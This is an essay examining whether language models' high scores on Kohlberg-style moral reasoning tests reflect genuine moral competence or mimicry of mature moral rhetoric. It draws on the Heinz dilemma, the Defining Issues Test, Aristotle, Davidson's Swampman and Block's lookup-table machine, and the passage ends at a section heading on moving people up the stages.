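# Mature Moral Explanations from Language Models That Never Grew Up: Competence or Mimicry

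## Moral stages, language models and the question between them

The Heinz dilemma is a short story that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) used to study how people reason about right and wrong. A woman is dying of cancer, and one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half the price. The druggist refuses to sell for less or to wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

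A ten-year-old may well say that Heinz should not steal the drug because the police will catch him. An adult may also say no, but because a town where people take whatever they badly need would soon have no shops. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will probably give an answer several paragraphs long. In that answer, the wife's right to life outweighs the druggist's right to his property, any impartial person would agree, and Heinz should still be ready to answer for the theft in court. By Kohlberg's standards, the model's answer is the most mature of the three.

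Kohlberg held that people reach mature moral explanations late, if at all, and only after going through simpler ones. The model had no childhood in which to do this. So either the early stages people go through are unnecessary for moral competence, or a system can produce the words of a mature moral reasoner without whatever produces them in people. Both how the model came to give its answers and what happens inside it when it gives one matter here. The two are easy to confuse because they go together in Kohlberg's theory.

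### Six kinds of reason

Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, distinguished six moral stages, each a kind of reason, and grouped them into three levels. People at the preconventional level (Stages 1 and 2) judge right and wrong by punishment, reward and the trading of favours. At the conventional level (Stages 3 and 4), people value the expectations of their family, group or nation in their own right, and want to uphold them as well as conform to them. At the postconventional level (Stages 5 and 6), people look for principles whose validity does not depend on who holds them. The reasons in the table are illustrations, a few of them adapted from answers in Crain's (1985) textbook chapter, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*.

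| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason to steal the drug | A reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | Authorities allow it and nobody punishes it | He asked first and took only something small, so he won't get into trouble | Thieves go to jail |
| 2. Exchange | It serves one's needs or repays a favour | He needs his wife to look after the children | A long sentence is a bad bargain |
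| 3. Approval and good relations | A good person in that role would do it | A loving husband would do no less | Decent people don't steal, and his family would be ashamed |
| 4. Social order | It fulfils a duty or upholds the law | He took on a duty to protect her when he married | If everyone with a good motive broke the law, there would be no law |
| 5. Social contract and rights | It respects basic rights and rules that people could freely agree to | Her right to live comes before a right to property | Citizens should change unfair laws by agreed procedures |
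| 6. Universal principles | It follows a principle that anyone could accept from any position | Not knowing whether one would be druggist or patient, one would put life first | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count equally |

People at any stage can defend either choice, so Kohlberg scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. A verdict is a poor guide even to what people would do. In a survey Kohlberg cites, three quarters of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might commit it.

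A single sentence can also belong to different stages. A young child and a law-abiding adult will both object that stealing is against the law. Crain explains that, when asked why that matters, the child can add only that people who steal get punished, while the adult has some idea of what laws do for a society. Different answers can also belong to the same stage. Kohlberg told boys in Taiwan about a man whose wife is starving and who cannot pay for food. Many said he should steal it, because if she died he would have to pay for her funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an indigenous people of the island, funerals were smaller, and boys there said he should steal the food because he needed his wife to cook. Kohlberg counted both answers as Stage 2.

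Stage 6 fits this separation of reason from verdict less well. Kohlberg thought that people who reasoned impartially, each imagining that he might turn out to be the druggist, the husband or the wife, would all agree that the wife must live. At this stage, then, the form of the reason largely determines the choice. Hardly anyone reasoned this way consistently, and Crain recounts that by the early 1980s Kohlberg had removed Stage 6 from his scoring manual, at least temporarily, and was scoring all postconventional answers as Stage 5.

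### Why a stage has a past

So far this is only a classification. Kohlberg made it a theory of development by adding claims about how the stages hang together.

Kohlberg called the sequence of stages invariant, meaning that people go through them in one order and skip none. They may move at different speeds and stop anywhere, but every adult at Stage 5 was once at Stage 4. A twenty-year follow-up of his own sample found no skipping, at least after he had revised the scoring. He also called each stage a structured whole, meaning that one stage organizes a person's reasoning across different problems. Someone who thinks about theft in terms of favours will think about promises that way as well. This consistency is a matter of degree. In 1971 Kohlberg put about half of most people's thinking at a single stage, and Crain gives a later figure of about two-thirds across nine dilemmas.

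Hierarchical integration matters most for the present question. This is the claim that each stage keeps the insights of the one before and reorganizes them. Kohlberg illustrates it with a boy named Richard, whom he asked over several years whether a doctor should end the life of a dying woman in pain. At thirteen, Richard thought it was up to her, since people put suffering animals down. At sixteen, he said that life comes from God and is not man's to take. At twenty, he spoke of rights that go with being human, and of each person as the centre of a world of his own. By twenty-four, he held that a human life has inherent value whether or not any particular person values it. At sixteen, Richard already believed that every life counts, but he based that belief on God's authority. His later answers kept the belief but based it on human rights and the inherent value of life.

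Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, describe the dependence in terms of perspective. To leave the preconventional level, a person must see beyond their own point of view and keep several in mind at once (their own, the other person's, the group's) while thinking the problem through. Postconventional reasoning then judges all these viewpoints by principles that could apply to anyone, so someone who could not keep the viewpoints in mind would have nothing to apply the principles to.

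Kohlberg thought that children build each new moral stage themselves, when disagreement with other people exposes the faults of the previous one. He denied that the stages unfold from a genetic blueprint or that parents and schools instil them. He also worried about mimicry long before language models existed. He complained that if a child repeats a few adult phrases and behaves well, most parents and many psychologists conclude that the child has adopted adult standards.

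Kohlberg could infer a person's developmental history from the structure of their moral reasoning, since anyone who really reasons at Stage 5 must have built the earlier stages first. But that inference rests on observations of human beings. A language model could have the structure of Stage 5 reasoning without that history, or it could lack both.

### The interview and the questionnaire

Kohlberg's own instrument was an interview. The interviewer presents a dilemma, asks what the character should do and why, and then asks follow-up questions, such as whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence the judge should give him. More dilemmas follow, and scorers match the answers to a manual. Psychologists call this a production task because people must produce the reasons themselves.

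The interviewer asks follow-up questions to find the reasoning behind an answer, since speakers at different stages can use the same words. Crain notes that speakers at Stage 4 and Stage 5 may both invoke a right to life, but a Stage 4 speaker bases that right on the values of their religion or society. Presumably, if the group put property above life, the speaker would too.

In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) still distrusted the interview. They argued that people can report their conclusions much better than how they reached them, and cited an experiment in which subjects preferred shapes that had been flashed too briefly to recognize, but could not say why. They also observed that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice Kohlberg had used as the model for Stage 6, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan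 sounded like feminists.

Their alternative is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a questionnaire from the 1970s in which people rate and rank ready-made considerations about a dilemma. This is a recognition task. The items are fragments of arguments, phrased as questions, and respondents must fill in the rest from what they already understand. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes a safeguard against bluffing. Some items sound lofty but mean nothing, and a person who ranks them highly is probably choosing them for how they sound.

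For a long time the main result of the DIT was the P-score, the percentage of ranking weight that goes to postconventional considerations. For each dilemma the respondent picks the four most important items. The top choice earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2, then 1. Suppose someone ranks these invented items for the Heinz story:

| Rank | Weight | Consideration | Type | Points towards P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
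| 1 | 4 | Which rights should any law on property protect first? | Postconventional | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Would people stop respecting the law if Heinz went free? | Stage 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | Could druggist and patient both accept the rule without knowing which of them they would be? | Postconventional | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Does Heinz act out of love for his wife? | Stage 3 | 0 |

That makes 6 points out of 10. The original test has six dilemmas, so the total is usually 60, the figure given in Western Sydney University's *What is the P score?* If the other five dilemmas add 4, 3, 7, 0 and 4 points, the sum is 24, and the P-score is 24 / 60 × 100 = 40. The score doesn't depend on whether the respondent thinks Heinz should steal, or on where the other 36 points went. A respondent who gave them all to law and order would score 40, as would one who gave them all to self-interest. A newer index, N2, has largely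 replaced the P-score. It also takes into account how much lower a person rates the personal-interest items than the postconventional ones.

Kohlberg never fully trusted the DIT and likened it to alchemy. It detects postconventional thinking more often than the interview does, which Rest and colleagues explain by comparing the DIT to picking out one's old telephone number from a list, which is easier than recalling it. There is little reason to expect the same gap in a language model, because it learns to produce text and routinely gives the kind of fluent answer that takes a person some effort in an interview.

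### What a model learns from

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network to improve its predictions. The text includes novels, court rulings, advice columns and moral philosophy, as well as textbook accounts of the Heinz dilemma with sample answers for every stage. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant by giving it examples of good replies and rewarding replies that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or that another model judges better by a written set of principles (Constitutional AI). Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that post-training rewards talk of human rights and universal principles whether or not the model has internalized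 those principles. Neither phase much resembles growing up, since playground quarrels and supreme court opinions are mixed together in the training text and no one checks that the model has mastered Stage 3 before it encounters Stage 4.

### Performance and competence

A system shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs. Moral competence also requires that it produce them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the distinction in an article on a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others. Lying to one's spouse, for example, is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, so the party should affect the verdict, while whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday should not. A system could get both cases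 right by repeating what people generally write about lies and parties, but that would be only performance. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He objects that researchers who credit models with moral expertise presume a capacity for which they have no tests.

This definition concerns only what produces the answer now. The claim that competence also requires a particular kind of history would need a separate argument.

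Stage scores do not measure competence either. A scorer who marks an answer as Stage 5 has classified the reason it gives, but has to assume that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the considerations that produced the answer. That assumption may be reasonable for people, though Rest and colleagues had doubts about it.

### Four readings of a high score

Language models score high on moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues placed 86 percent of more than 600 model answers at Stages 5 and 6, where they would expect about 20 percent of people's answers. It is much less clear what these scores imply.

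Perhaps moral competence does not require the stages. Children may go through them because they begin by seeing only their own side, can keep few viewpoints in mind, and encounter courts and governments late. A learner without those limits might go straight to rights and principles, much as a student today can learn astronomy without first believing that the sun goes round the earth. Kohlberg would then have mistaken a fact about human childhood for a fact about morality. This reading would gain support if models' verdicts depended only on the morally relevant facts of a case.

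Kasat and colleagues prefer a less flattering account, which they call moral ventriloquism. They suggest that models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning through post-training, without the development that it normally reflects. They offer this as a hypothesis and grant that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model genuinely reasons about morality. Few would dispute that models lack human moral development. The claim worth testing is that they also lack the structure of mature moral reasoning, which does not follow from the lack of human development. Kasat and colleagues expect a model that had developed moral reasoning to show something like the human spread of stages, with most answers at Stage 4. This comes close to assuming that moral reasoning can develop only as it does in humans.

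A model might also have a different kind of partial competence. It might weigh harm and consent properly in familiar cases but overlook them in strange ones, or reach a sound verdict by one process and compose the explanation by another. Its reasoning as a whole may not fit a single stage, and if it doesn't, a single score would average over strengths and gaps. Researchers would have to find out which considerations affect the model's verdicts, and in which cases.

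The problem may also lie with the tests, since stage scoring could be measuring command of moral language in people too. Critics have long charged that Kohlberg's scale really measures political ideology, and some of the DIT's own statistics are consistent with that charge. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports that education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in scores, in samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates, and that scores typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65. Schooling may deepen a person's reasoning, teach a way of talking, or do both. Rest and colleagues reply that height and weight are also correlated but are still different things, and the center adds that DIT scores carry information beyond verbal ability and political attitudes. These are fair answers to the charge that the score measures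 only politics or verbal skill, but they don't establish how high a respondent with a vast moral vocabulary and no experience of moral life could score. Psychologists had no such respondent to test before language models.

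## Whether moral competence requires a history

A speaker who has a vast moral vocabulary but no experience of moral life is new to psychologists, though philosophers have argued about similar cases since Aristotle. Many have held that nobody can be morally competent without the right kind of past, however well they talk. This claim can mean several things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

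### Three ways a past could matter

According to the *constitution claim*, having developed in a certain way is part of what it is to be morally competent. Being a widow likewise consists partly in what happened earlier. A widow is someone whose spouse has died, so if a machine assembled a perfect copy of a widow, the copy would not be a widow, even though it would have the same grief.

The *route claim* grants that competence depends only on how someone is now, but holds that only a certain kind of history can make anyone that way. Similarly, years of running are the only known way to get a marathon runner's heart, though an exact copy would pump just as well. The *evidence claim*, which is weaker still, treats a history as a good sign of competence, just as logged hours are a good sign that a pilot can land in fog.

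| Claim | What would count against it | What follows for a model without a childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A convincing case of competence without the past, even an imaginary one | It is not competent, whatever happens inside it |
| Route | A real system that became competent some other way | It is not competent, unless its training was a history of the right kind |
| Evidence | Other signs that are just as reliable | It may be competent, but its words alone don't show it |

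The evidence claim alone undermines the inference from good answers to competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in five is competent at some kind of moral problem, and that nine in ten competent people give a principled answer to it, as does one in ten of the others. Among 100 people, 18 competent ones and 8 others will then give the principled answer, so a person who gives it has about a 69 percent chance (18 in 26) of being competent. Now suppose that one in five systems trained on text full of principled answers is competent, and that 95 percent of both the competent and the incompetent ones give such an answer. A system that gives the principled answer then has a 20 percent chance of being competent, the same as before it answered.

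A model's answer is no longer evidence for or against its moral competence. The lack of a childhood gives critics such as Kasat and colleagues good reason to distrust a model's mature rhetoric, but it does not prove that the model lacks moral competence.

### Beginners, drunks and actors

The oldest version of the complaint comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BCE. In Book 7 he asks how people can know that an act is bad and do it anyway. Part of his answer is that people gripped by anger or desire have knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. They can still say the right things, but he thinks this doesn't prove that they know them. Drunks can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners in a science can string its phrases together before they know it, because knowledge "must become part of oneself, and that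 takes time." He compares the way people talk when they lose control of themselves to the way actors speak on a stage.

The example of the drunk counts against reading Aristotle's remark about beginners as a plain statement that competence needs a history, a reading that would suit people who distrust language models. The drunk has the history, since he learned his Empedocles properly years ago, but he still isn't in possession of what he knows. Like the beginner and the actor, he now says the words without the connections that would make them his own. People normally acquire those connections over time, which is the route claim: a history is the usual way to become competent.

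Aristotle also says that a person acts on a general belief together with a particular one. Someone may know that dry food is good for all human beings and that he is a human being, yet not know, or not attend to, the fact that the food in front of him is dry. The general belief then has no effect on what he eats, even though he could lecture accurately on diet.

The same gap explains a remark in Book 6 that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom. Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a reasoned capacity to act well with regard to human goods. It requires knowledge of particular situations as well as general truths, and people learn particulars through years of experience. Mathematical objects are abstractions, so a boy can grasp them fully. Aristotle suggests that in subjects whose first principles come from experience,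 the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language." He even thinks that experience without theory can be more useful than theory without experience. A man who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do more for his health than one who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light.

An obvious reply is that a language model has encountered more particular situations than any old person has, since its training text describes millions of quarrels, betrayals and deathbeds. If the young fall short because they are inexperienced, perhaps the model has made up for its own inexperience by reading.

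I doubt that Aristotle would accept this, because he compares the grasp of particulars to perception. Someone who describes a case has already noticed what matters in it and left out the rest. When a novelist mentions that a guest laughed a little too late, the reader doesn't have to notice it unaided, as a dinner host would. The writer of the Heinz dilemma has likewise picked out the price, the loan and the refusal, so a respondent has to weigh these facts but not find them. A model could do very well on such material and still resemble Aristotle's young mathematician. Researchers can test his doubt on models that work from images or carry out long tasks on their own, because those models have to do more of the noticing themselves.

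### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, ties moral speech to the speaker's life more directly than Aristotle does. He draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a story about Adam, whose father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment, the father will probably live another decade in reduced health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly.

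Most readers will find Adam shallow, but nobody would say that of Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, or of Charles, who has a good garage diagnose a strange engine noise. Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, whereas anyone could do Brian's sum for him.

But the story changes two things at once, because Adam hands over his decision and hands it to a machine. He would look scarcely better if he had phoned a wise uncle, done as he was told and slept just as soundly. Sparrow more or less agrees, since he holds that no adviser can relieve Adam of the decision. The case against the machine therefore has to come from what Sparrow says about moral authority.

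Sparrow argues that two people can say the same thing about grief or loyalty and only one of them be worth listening to. The difference is whether the speaker stands behind the words, which depends partly on the life the speaker has led. A sentiment that is profound when a moral exemplar says it is banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines, he argues, have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or bodies expressive enough for anyone to tell a wise machine from a foolish one. He adds that a decision is never really a decision *for* a machine, because it makes no sense to suppose that a machine might be haunted by remorse.

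The constitution claim seems right about authority. Someone who has nursed a dying parent has a standing to advise Adam that nobody can get by reading. But a person can be competent without having that authority. A stranger on a train may weigh everything in Adam's situation correctly, and for the correct reasons, while Adam has no cause to listen. When Sparrow speaks of lives that might *demonstrate* understanding, he treats a life as evidence of understanding, which might be shown in other ways. A person's capacity for remorse is a fact about them now rather than about their history. Sparrow would resist dividing his view this way. Following Gaita, he holds that shallowness and sentimentality are themselves ways of being wrong about a moral matter, and not just causes of error. Even then, shallowness is a fault in the thinking itself, however the thinker came to think that way.

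Gogoshin (2023) replies directly in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* by changing the story so that Adam's adviser is Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is paralysed by distress, time is short, and nobody else knows him or his father as well. He consults Hal and accepts that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin expects that readers will no longer want to criticize Adam, and is probably right. The history that makes Hal's advice good is one of watching someone else's life. But Hal only works out what fits Adam's values and may have none of its own, so the story shows less about moral competence than about good advice, as Gogoshin concedes.

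Gogoshin's more general point is a stronger objection. In people, the capacity for remorse may be connected with empathy, and empathy may be the root of moral knowledge and motivation. But even if human morality works this way, something without remorse might still be able to detect what matters morally and be moved by it. Objecting that a machine's values come from outside doesn't help either, because people's values also do, at least in part.

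### Duplicates without a past

A clean way to test the constitution claim is to remove the past and keep everything else the same. In his essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference.

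Davidson concluded from the Swampman story that the past matters to thought, though people who meet the story second-hand often assume he meant the opposite. In his view, Swampman, his replica, cannot recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it through dealings with houses. Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts. This conclusion rests on externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. In Davidson's version, it depends partly on the thinker's past dealings with those things.

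If Davidson is right, moral competence requires a history, just as thought does. Suppose Swampman sees a man drop his wallet, runs after him and hands it back. A competent person does this because the wallet belongs to the man. On Davidson's view, Swampman has no thoughts about wallets or owners, so this can't be his reason, and he has performed well without being competent.

Philosophers have resisted Davidson's conclusion in several ways. Some of his examples rely on words like "recognize" and "remember", which imply earlier contact by definition. Swampman trivially remembers nobody, but it is much less obvious that he can't see that a child is in pain. Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Cow-Sharks, Magnets, and Swampman*, thought the coincidence so absurd that intuitions about it were worthless. Others reject externalism. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of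 Large Language Models*, describe one rival, conceptual role semantics, on which a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it supports. Classifying something as a dog, for example, partly consists in being ready to infer that it is an animal. Swampman's concepts would support all of Davidson's inferences from the start. Freire and colleagues are unsure that the theory fits language models, whose processing may not resemble the kind it describes.

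Even if externalism is true, Davidson's Swampman argument does not give stage theorists what they need. The argument requires causal contact with the things one thinks about, but it does not require anyone to pass through selfishness before reaching principle. After a few months of living in a house and quarrelling with friends, Swampman would have had that contact with houses and friends. Davidson's reason for denying him thoughts about them would be weakening, even though Swampman had never been a child.

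Unlike Swampman, a language model acquired its words from text by people who had kept promises and buried their parents. Whether this second-hand contact is enough is disputed. Freire and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on the messages of two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. The octopus can manage small talk, but its imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. This differs from the case of Swampman, whom nobody could ever detect. Bender and Koller give a reason to think that learning from text alone will fail somewhere. This is a route claim, and it can be tested by looking for those failures.

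The American philosopher Alfred Mele has used similar cases to ask about autonomy and responsibility. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a devoted philosopher who came to her values through years of reflection. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted but has other interests, until a dean who wants more publications has her brainwashed into a psychological twin of Ann. Mele argues that Ann's values are her own in a way that Beth's are not, though the two now think alike. He draws a negative condition from the case, that a person must not have acquired her values through a process that bypassed her capacity to control her own mind. Mele also considers instant agents, adults who come into existence with their values and skills complete. They meet this condition because they have no past.

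If the dean had implanted kindness instead of industry, Beth would notice a student's distress just as Ann does and help for the same reason. She would be as competent as Ann, but her history would put in doubt whether she deserved the credit. Post-training raises the same doubt about a language model, though perhaps less strongly, since it is not clear that the pretrained network had any settled values for developers to override.

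None of these stories touches the route claim. Lightning does not in fact turn trees into moral philosophers, and someone who thinks that only a human upbringing produces moral competence can enjoy Swampman and change nothing. What would refute the route claim is a real system that got there otherwise. Chess supplied such a case: every master used to be a person who had spent years at the board, and then programs without a human chess career began to beat them. But everyone agrees on what it is to win at chess. For moral competence, one first has to say what a system would need to have inside it now. (Whether even people need the stages in Kohlberg's order is a question for studies of people.)

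### What a competent system would need now

Swampman has the complete inner workings of a mature person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with hardly any. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine can converse sensibly about anything, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

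A moral version of this machine would have a table filled with replies that a careful ethicist would give. If asked about a patient who refuses a transfusion, it would answer that she has the right to refuse. If the question added that she is delirious, it would correctly change its advice, but only because the new question leads to a different row. It would never work anything out from her refusal or her delirium. So in principle, a machine could give right answers, and change them in the right way when the case changes, without being morally competent.

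Nobody could build the table in practice. If a questioner could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn, ten turns would allow 10 to the power of 30 conversations. A clerk who filled in a trillion rows a second would need about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A language model stores vastly less than the table would, yet it gives sensible replies to conversations that nobody has had before, so it cannot simply be looking them up. It must be using a more compact method, which might be moral reasoning or might be a mix of memorized verdicts for common dilemmas and loose verbal associations for the rest. Freire and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues, who wrote the *Nature* paper on moral competence, call the difficulty of telling reasoning from reproduced patterns the facsimile problem.

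Aristotle noted that someone can arrive at the right act by false reasoning, and denied that this is good deliberation. That comes a little closer to saying what competence is than Block's machine, which shows only what it isn't. A doctor who mixes up two charts might happen to prescribe the correct drug, but the prescription doesn't depend on anything true about the patient.

The British philosopher Alison Hills gives a fuller account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor asks a reliable friend about eating meat, is told that it is wrong, and believes it. Hills is willing to say that Eleanor knows it is wrong, but not that she understands *why*. For Hills, understanding why consists of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply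 the reason when given the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

Suppose a nurse reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. Someone who understands why this is wrong can explain that the neighbour gave up the information only for treatment. They will also see, without help, that a bank clerk who looks up a friend's balance for fun has done much the same thing, and that the nurse may open the file if the neighbour has just collapsed. Someone who has only memorized "don't read other people's files" will miss what the clerk did wrong and may leave the file closed when the neighbour needs help.

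Hills's list of abilities does not include having a past. An agent created in an instant could have every ability on it, and a person of seventy might lack most of them. Explaining in one's own words is only one item, and the easiest for a system that learned from other people's explanations, so a language model's skill at it should not be given too much weight. Applying a reason to an unfamiliar case is harder to fake, which is why tests of transfer matter so much. But as Block warned, a big enough lookup table would pass a behavioural test for all of these abilities, so one has to take Hills literally when she speaks of drawing a conclusion *from* a reason.

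Freire and colleagues distinguish two senses of moral competence. The weaker covers only identifying and evaluating moral considerations and judging appropriately, while the stronger also includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They hold that current models lack the stronger kind, and they regard it as contested whether models have even the weaker kind. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than against human performance. If human development is only one possible route to competence, that is a sensible place to start, since a model may score well against a human baseline by sounding like the people it learned from.

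### Moral norms without an upbringing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, require motivation as well as judgment, and see no conceptual reason an AI couldn't have both. They start from John Rawls, whose theory of justice also informed Kohlberg's Stage 6. Rawls held that citizens need a capacity for a sense of justice, which means they must be able to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them, not merely in line with them. Understanding and applying principles are fairly ordinary cognitive skills, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no obstacle to an AI's having them. Acting from principle is harder because it seems to require the right sort of motive.

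Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond by asking why Rawls needed the motive. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them and defect once they have the upper hand. On this reading, the problem is that their compliance is fragile. People who act from a principle are disposed to follow it across circumstances, including those where breaking it would benefit them. Moral education produces this disposition in people, and training, a written constitution, or some other mechanism might produce it in an AI. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mainly want to show that the capacity does not require consciousness, but the same reasoning counts against requiring a childhood, because the disposition could have other causes.

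They credit frontier models with considerable skill in moral reasoning but not with this capacity, which they expect would take deliberate design to produce. They also doubt that a bare language model could ever have it, partly because Rawls's moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life. A model instance that runs for several minutes and then vanishes has no time to keep a commitment. This requirement concerns a system's future more than its past. The system needs memory and stable commitments from now on, and it could begin to have them without ever having been immature.

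The argument is weakest where it moves from acting for the right reasons to acting reliably. Among the mechanisms that might make an agent reliable, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list software that monitors the agent and blocks any proposed action that breaks the rules. A thief with an incorruptible chaperone would also reliably leave shops without stealing, but nobody would credit the thief with a sense of justice. One could reply that the relevant agent is the thief and chaperone together, but then it matters how the chaperone recognizes theft. If it does so by matching keywords, the pair is reliable only until someone thinks of a new way to steal. Robustness is good evidence that a system responds to moral considerations, and better evidence the wider the range of circumstances, but it isn't the same thing as responding to them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that methods for inspecting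 a model's internal workings could help show whether the principles motivate its behavior.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, redefines moral competence as a functional property, a matter of reliable behaviour. He proposes ten criteria for it, including agreement with widely accepted moral principles, sensitivity to context, and openness to correction, and uses a self-driving public bus as his running example. His definition invites the charge of moral fakery, which is that a system meeting every criterion would have only the appearance of morality.

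Brophy concedes nearly all of the premise. He assumes that language models have no moral agency, thinks it unlikely that they have genuine understanding, and accepts that their explanations may have little to do with how they reached their answers. But he denies that any of this has to be settled before a system goes into service. In his view, a city council needs to know whether the bus behaves as a decent human driver would, and whether it can give passengers reasons that they can examine. Justification then becomes a public performance that people can assess rather than a report on an inner process.

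This standard has a lot to recommend it for buying a self-driving bus, since we don't ask human drivers to prove that their motives are pure either. But what Brophy calls competence is close to what others call performance, and renaming it doesn't solve the problem that the distinction between the two was meant to address. Block's table would be safe to deploy because its programmers filled in every row, but nobody can do that for every situation a bus might meet. Engineers can test the bus in some thousands of situations, but their confidence about all the others rests on an assumption about why it did well in those. If it braked for children because they were children, it will probably brake for children in carnival costumes too, but it may not if it braked because of their school uniforms.

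## Whether people must pass through the stages in order

A language model's lack of a childhood counts against its moral competence only if people must go through the earlier stages to reach principled reasoning. Kohlberg claimed both that people go through the stages in order and that they can't reach principled reasoning any other way, but almost all the research tests only the first claim.

### Fifty-one boys over twenty years

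Kohlberg's early evidence came from interviews with boys of different ages in Chicago, in which the older boys reasoned at higher stages. Crain explains that this could not show whether each boy had passed through the stages in order. A sixteen-year-old at Stage 4 might have jumped there straight from Stage 2, and finding out would have required interviewing him repeatedly as he grew up.

The first two major studies to follow the same people over time, by Kohlberg and Kramer (1969) and by Holstein (1973), retested teenagers every three years. Most of them stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had moved back. Kohlberg blamed his scoring manual, which he already thought relied too heavily on the content of people's answers and too little on the reasoning behind them. He and his colleagues wrote a new manual and partly redefined the stages.

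Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues worked out the new scoring on seven boys from the original sample. They then applied it to 51 others, whom they had retested at least twice over twenty years, at intervals of three or four years. In the results, published in 1983, none of the 51 skipped a stage, and three boys, or about 6 percent, showed signs of going backwards. Crain adds that four other longitudinal studies from those years found much the same, though two found more regression, up to 15 percent.

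This evidence is stronger than it may look. The interviews were three or four years apart, so a boy could easily have passed through Stage 3 between two of them and appeared to skip it. It was also right to use different boys to write the manual and to test it. But Kohlberg redesigned his measure after the first results came out wrong, and orderly progress was one of the things he wanted from the new one. Rest and colleagues argue that a measure of moral judgment should meet several tests of validity, not just show orderly progress in longitudinal studies.

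The study has the least evidence about the step into postconventional reasoning (Stage 5), which matters most for judging language models. Under the new scoring, Stage 4 did not become the most common stage until the boys were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and never became common. Finding no skips among 51 people is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a true skipping rate of up to about 6 percent. If only six of them had reached Stage 5 (an invented number), finding no skips among those six would be compatible with a rate of up to 39 percent.

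### The stage nobody reached

Kohlberg dropped Stage 6 from the standard scoring partly because there was nobody at that stage to follow over time. The other reason was that he thought his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5.

In theory, Stages 5 and 6 differ over civil disobedience, among other things. At Stage 5, people are reluctant to break a law unless it clearly violates someone's rights, because they are committed to changing laws by democratic means. At Stage 6, they think, as Martin Luther King did, that laws are valid only insofar as they are just, so people have a duty to disobey unjust ones and accept the penalty. The Heinz dilemma is a poor test of this difference because a life is at stake, so someone at either stage can excuse the theft.

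Kohlberg kept Stage 6 as a "theoretical stage", which is awkward for a theory of development because, as Rest and colleagues point out, he defined the whole sequence from the perspective of its highest stages. Stage 6 is a philosopher's account of where development ought to lead. Researchers have no longitudinal record of people reaching it by way of Stage 5, so when they score a language model's answer as Stage 6, they can't conclude anything from the model's lack of such a record.

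### Trying to move people up

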